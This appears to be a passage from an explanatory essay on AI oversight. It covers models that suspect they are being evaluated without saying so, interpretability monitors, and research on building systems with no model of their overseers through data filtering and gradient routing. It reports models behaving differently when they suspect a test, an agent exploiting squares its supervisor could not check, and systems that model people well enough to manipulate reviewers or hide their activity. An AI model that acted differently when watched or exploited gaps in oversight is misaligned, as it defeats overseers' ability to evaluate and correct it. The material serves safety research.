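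Changing the prompt may work better than changing the model's internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a particular trait in order to study it. This one outputs a special marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering with vectors worked less well than prompting. But a model can doubt a prompt, and if it suspected a trick, it might not act naturally.

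Models may also be able to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) trained seven models to recognise when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the additions, named the added concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms. The models needed special training to do this, and the training made them more susceptible to steering. Still, a model that detected an intervention could take it as evidence of a test, which is the belief the intervention was meant to remove.

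### Unspoken suspicions in a frontier model

Developers have more reason to worry about test awareness when a model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unmentioned awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, including in a simulated scenario where the model had an opportunity for blackmail. The model didn't blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it suspected one. Its good behavior is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

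To measure this more broadly, they took descriptions at 50 random words of each transcript and counted the model as aware if a grader found signs of test awareness in any of them. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions. But because one flagged description is enough to count, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, with independent errors, would flag about 39% of transcripts from a model with no suspicion.

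The comparison with ordinary use is therefore more informative than the raw rate. The researchers found more signs of awareness in sixteen kinds of evaluation than in several kinds of real traffic. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and changed as expected when they steered the model's test awareness. These results held even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested. This is good evidence that the method can detect unspoken awareness, though nobody can check directly what the model believed.

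In an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the same method found that the model was reasoning about a presumed grader without mentioning it in its output. This reasoning is a picture of an overseer in the strict sense, because it concerns how someone would judge the work. Developers could read it without having a cleanly separated human component.

Outside evaluators already treat test awareness as a practical problem. Heidari and colleagues report that one such evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output so often included the claim that it was being tested.

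### How far developers can rely on these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

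*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the reasons for that change, uses Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first example.

Monitors that read internal activity are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their effectiveness or limits well.

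Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of a technique for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original averages over many positions in a text, including some that add mostly noise. The new version sorts the activity into groups, learns to ignore groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It more reliably reveals the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning.

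Better reading won't by itself make edits selective. A monitor can be useful despite some false details if a person checks its alarms, but an edit takes effect whether or not the engineer understands what the direction does. There is also less evidence for selective edits than for reading. The reward experiment compared its edit with a random vector, but only on one artificial prompt. The user-model experiment used a wider range of questions, and its edits changed at least one factual answer.

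Using a reading tool in training could also make the tool less useful. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, warns against rewarding models for internal activity that looks harmless when translated. Such training might remove the unwanted reasoning, or it might only teach the model to represent that reasoning in a form the translator describes as harmless.

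## Could the human part be left out altogether?

Designers who can't reliably read or edit a system's model of its overseer could try to build a system without one. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were mainly concerned with models of how people judge things, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. They wanted researchers to put more effort into systems that work without such models, though they didn't consider their arguments decisive.

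### A transit system that looks good

Their main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up cities, where its designs look sensible and come with evidence that they are good. The developers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much to trust a design that looks good should depend on whether the system models people. If it models only transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models how the developers judge designs, it may have found a bad design whose flaws they will miss. They compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, which makes a high exam score weaker evidence of knowledge.

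Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, they also approve 10% of the bad designs, so about 90% of approved designs are good. If the system can predict which flaws the reviewers overlook, and they approve 80% of the bad designs as a result, only about 54% of approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

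Leaving out the human model doesn't make the review fully independent, because developers change the system and try again when reviewers reject a design. They may eventually arrive at a version whose flaws nobody notices. If each flawed version had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of seven would pass about half the time. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, while a system with a human model can look for convincing designs throughout its search.

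### Bugs and manipulation

Their second argument is about bugs. If a bug makes a system pursue the wrong goal, they would rather that goal be about abstract puzzles than people. One of their toy examples is a goal with its sign reversed.

When OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Without information about what people disliked, the bug could not have steered the model so precisely towards it.

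Third, a system that models people accurately has much of what it needs to manipulate them. It can predict the mistakes they will make and the loopholes they will overlook, and these predictions would help it hide its activity or get past security. The storeroom robot's label over a cracked crate is a simple example.

Leaving out the human part might also make monitoring easier, though the post doesn't make this argument. It may be easier to tell whether a system models people at all than whether it uses that model honestly. In a system built for chemistry, any sign of a model of the overseer would be a warning. A household robot would normally have such a model, so a monitor would have to work out how the robot was using it.

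Kumar and Garrabrant also mention two concerns that depend on how closely the models resemble people. First, a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences and therefore matter morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Second, because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might develop parts with their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely.

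### What such a system gives up

Perhaps the most serious objection is that avoiding human models also means giving up much human oversight. Developers can reward a system based on its results alone, such as how closely a predicted protein structure matches the measured one. They can also give feedback on its reasoning, but this teaches the system a lot about the people giving it. Without such feedback, the system has to find its own way of reasoning, which may be strange and hard to check. Leaving people out reduces the risk of manipulation but increases the risk of reasoning that nobody understands, and it isn't clear which risk is larger.

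The system would also be less useful. Designers have to specify which of its many possible behaviours they want, and each yes-or-no fact about what they want can at best halve the possibilities. Twenty such facts can pick out one behaviour from about a million, while ten would leave about a thousand. These facts are information about people. A developer that withheld them could fall behind competitors that didn't, unless it had a large lead or all developers agreed to the same limits.

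Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge much of this. Even a system that excels at proving theorems doesn't obviously help bring about a future people want. When designers write out goals explicitly, they tend to omit something they care about, and modelling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks.

Information about people also leaks into tasks that seem unrelated to them. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains clues about whoever designed it. Methods that penalise side effects need a rule for which changes to the world matter, and the rule usually reflects what people value.

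The protection might not last, either. A chemistry system that knows nothing about people would struggle to deceive them. But if it became far more capable than people and sought more resources, it would have a reason to learn about whoever controlled those resources, and it might learn quickly.

### Hiding the overseer during training

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considers a more limited omission, in which designers hide information about people or about the training process from a network. This would make it harder for the network to act like the human simulator in the vault example, which predicts what people would say, so training might favor honest answers instead.

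Christiano prefers other approaches and raises several objections to this one. The things people make reveal how they think, so a robot could learn from shelf labels which differences between crates matter to the staff. The training answers also reveal how people understand the world, as in the vault example. Finally, the method would depend on withholding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

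It would be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. A commenter on the post considers training a second network, the adversary, to extract facts about people from the first network's activity, while training the first network to prevent this. But the adversary might learn those facts from its own training. If designers limited its training to avoid this, the first network might defeat it by scrambling the information. If the hidden information were an artificial secret, designers could repeat the experiment with different secrets and see whether the adversary's answers changed to match. They can't do this for facts about people, because they would need worlds with different kinds of people.

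### Filtering the training data

Researchers have made more progress on removing particular subjects from language models. The simplest method is to delete text about the subject before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to leave out biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed documents that contained several terms from a blocklist, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

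However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. Similarly, a robot that had never read about people might learn its supervisor's habits from a log of her verdicts.

Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the medical words and passages from each document. On medical text, their largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other multiple-choice tests. More aggressive token filtering made models worse at predicting biology text, but less so than document filtering that removed the same amount of medical ability.

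### Directing what each part learns

Filtering works only as well as the labels that identify the unwanted text. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, keeps the text but controls which part of the network learns from it. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. In a simple form of gradient routing,

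change in weight = −η · m · gradient

where η sets the size of the step and m is 0 or 1. For text about viruses, m is 1 in a region of the network reserved for that subject and 0 everywhere else. After training, the designers delete the region.

In their largest language model, with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region initially damaged predictions of general text even more than predictions of virology text. They repaired the model with a little general training, then retrained it on two virology documents to see how much of the lost ability returned. Its error ended up 0.182 nats above the original level on virology text and 0.032 nats above it on general text. The typical probability it gave the correct next token was about 17% lower on virology text and 3% lower on general text, so the removal was selective but far from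 complete.

The main advantage of gradient routing is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region starts specialising in a subject, it also helps process unlabelled text on that subject, so most of what the network learns from that text ends up there too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text.

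Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to reach an ordinary model's level of biology knowledge, the same as after strict filtering. A model whose biology knowledge was removed after training needed only 13 million tokens. Gradient routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

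Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and could switch each one off. When half the training text had no labels, the model with modules switched off was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering the training text instead left a model as good at those subjects as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Even 60% is a lot, probably because general skill with language helps a model predict text on any subject. When all the text was labelled, removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

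Gradient routing can also remove a behaviour instead of knowledge. In another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could check only some squares, and the agent could see which. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost on squares the supervisor could check, but to go to a nearby ghost on the others. With gradient routing, one part of the network learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts. Using only the diamond part, the agent sought diamonds even when the supervisor couldn't check. With checks on 5% of squares, it did about as well as the alternatives with checks on 30%.

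That network had only 273,000 parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning at 8 billion parameters and fine-tuning at 32 billion. Removing unintended behaviors may be more practical than removing the human component, because designers want to stop a system from exploiting gaps in oversight, but the system may need to know about its overseer for other reasons.

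### Why people are harder to remove than virology

None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of people. They targeted much narrower subjects, which appear in far less text. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text that Shilov and colleagues used. To check that the model kept its general knowledge, they tested it on articles about culture, geography, history and society, which are largely about people. Filtering out text about people would therefore remove much of the general knowledge a designer would be trying to keep.

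The remaining text would still contain clues about people. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. A model could likewise learn about reviewers from a physics paper that thanks one for spotting an error.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and doubt that it works for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text. An understanding of people includes some precise facts, but most of it probably comes from patterns spread across nearly everything people write. Removing this understanding may also be impossible without damaging other abilities, a problem that Cloud and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both call entanglement. Deleting the relevant parts of the model after training looks no easier, since removing a language model's most important social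 neurons barely affected its social reasoning.

A narrower target might be more realistic. How developers grade and monitor AI systems is a small, specific subject, like virology. Filtering out text about it could leave a system less able to predict its own overseer while keeping its general understanding of people. But the system could still guess a good deal about its overseer from that general understanding, and it would learn about its judges directly from training on human approval. Roland and colleagues haven't tested how such training affects the separation between their modules.

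### Systems that start without people

Some systems have little need for a human model. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. A Go program can learn by playing against itself, and the rules determine who wins. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated environments is much less likely to produce human models than training on text and video made by people.

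Designers could also write a world model by hand, as a formal specification of the possible states and the rules for moving between them. Like the environment channel described earlier, such a model can include people's actions without predicting them. The storeroom robot could use it to check that no sequence of button presses would trap its arm in the conveyor. But the robot could not use it to tell which plan the supervisor was more likely to approve.

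*Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a "standalone" world model, which contains knowledge about the world but no agent that acts on it. A learning process would compress a large, varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language that people can read, such as Python. The hope is that a good compression would describe each regularity once and build complex things out of simpler ones, so that people could study the model like a large piece of software. The plan requires solving open problems, including how to recognise the same object when it appears in different forms and how to sort raw data into useful examples. *Research Agenda* also acknowledges that a powerful enough model might be dangerous even without an agent, for example if it simulated one.

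This plan leaves out the agent but still models people. Its examples of things to model include economies, companies and human minds, and one hoped-for use is that the model could help scientists copy a mind onto a computer. If the plan worked, designers might be able to find the human component and read it, but they would be separating that component from the rest of the model rather than leaving it out.

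### When omission is better than separation

Leaving out the human part works best when designers can judge a result without asking a person and people don't affect what happens along the way. Suppose an ultrasound scanner, instead of the supervisor, decides whether the robot has repaired a cracked crate. The robot doesn't need to know what she believes, and it gets no reward for using a label that only hides the crack from the camera. The robot might still find a way to fool the scanner, but it would have no reason to choose one that also fooled her, so her inspection would be a more independent check.

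This also avoids leakage between the human and environment components, because a robot that has never learned about the supervisor has no information about her to leak until it starts receiving some.

The human part can't be left out when people affect the outcome being predicted. Suppose a supervisor presses a button to start a conveyor. A robot without a model of her can't predict which crates will leave. Training it to predict this better will also lead it to learn about her, unless designers supply her button presses as an input.

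Many real tasks fall between these cases. An AI transit planner can calculate travel times and reliability without modelling anyone, but it needs to know something about passengers to forecast how many people will leave their cars at home. Its designers could give it forecasts from another source, and it would then need no model of passengers. If it has to make the forecasts itself, the designers could still withhold information about the people who will review its plans. But passengers and reviewers are both people, so what it learns about how passengers choose a route may help it predict how reviewers will judge a plan.
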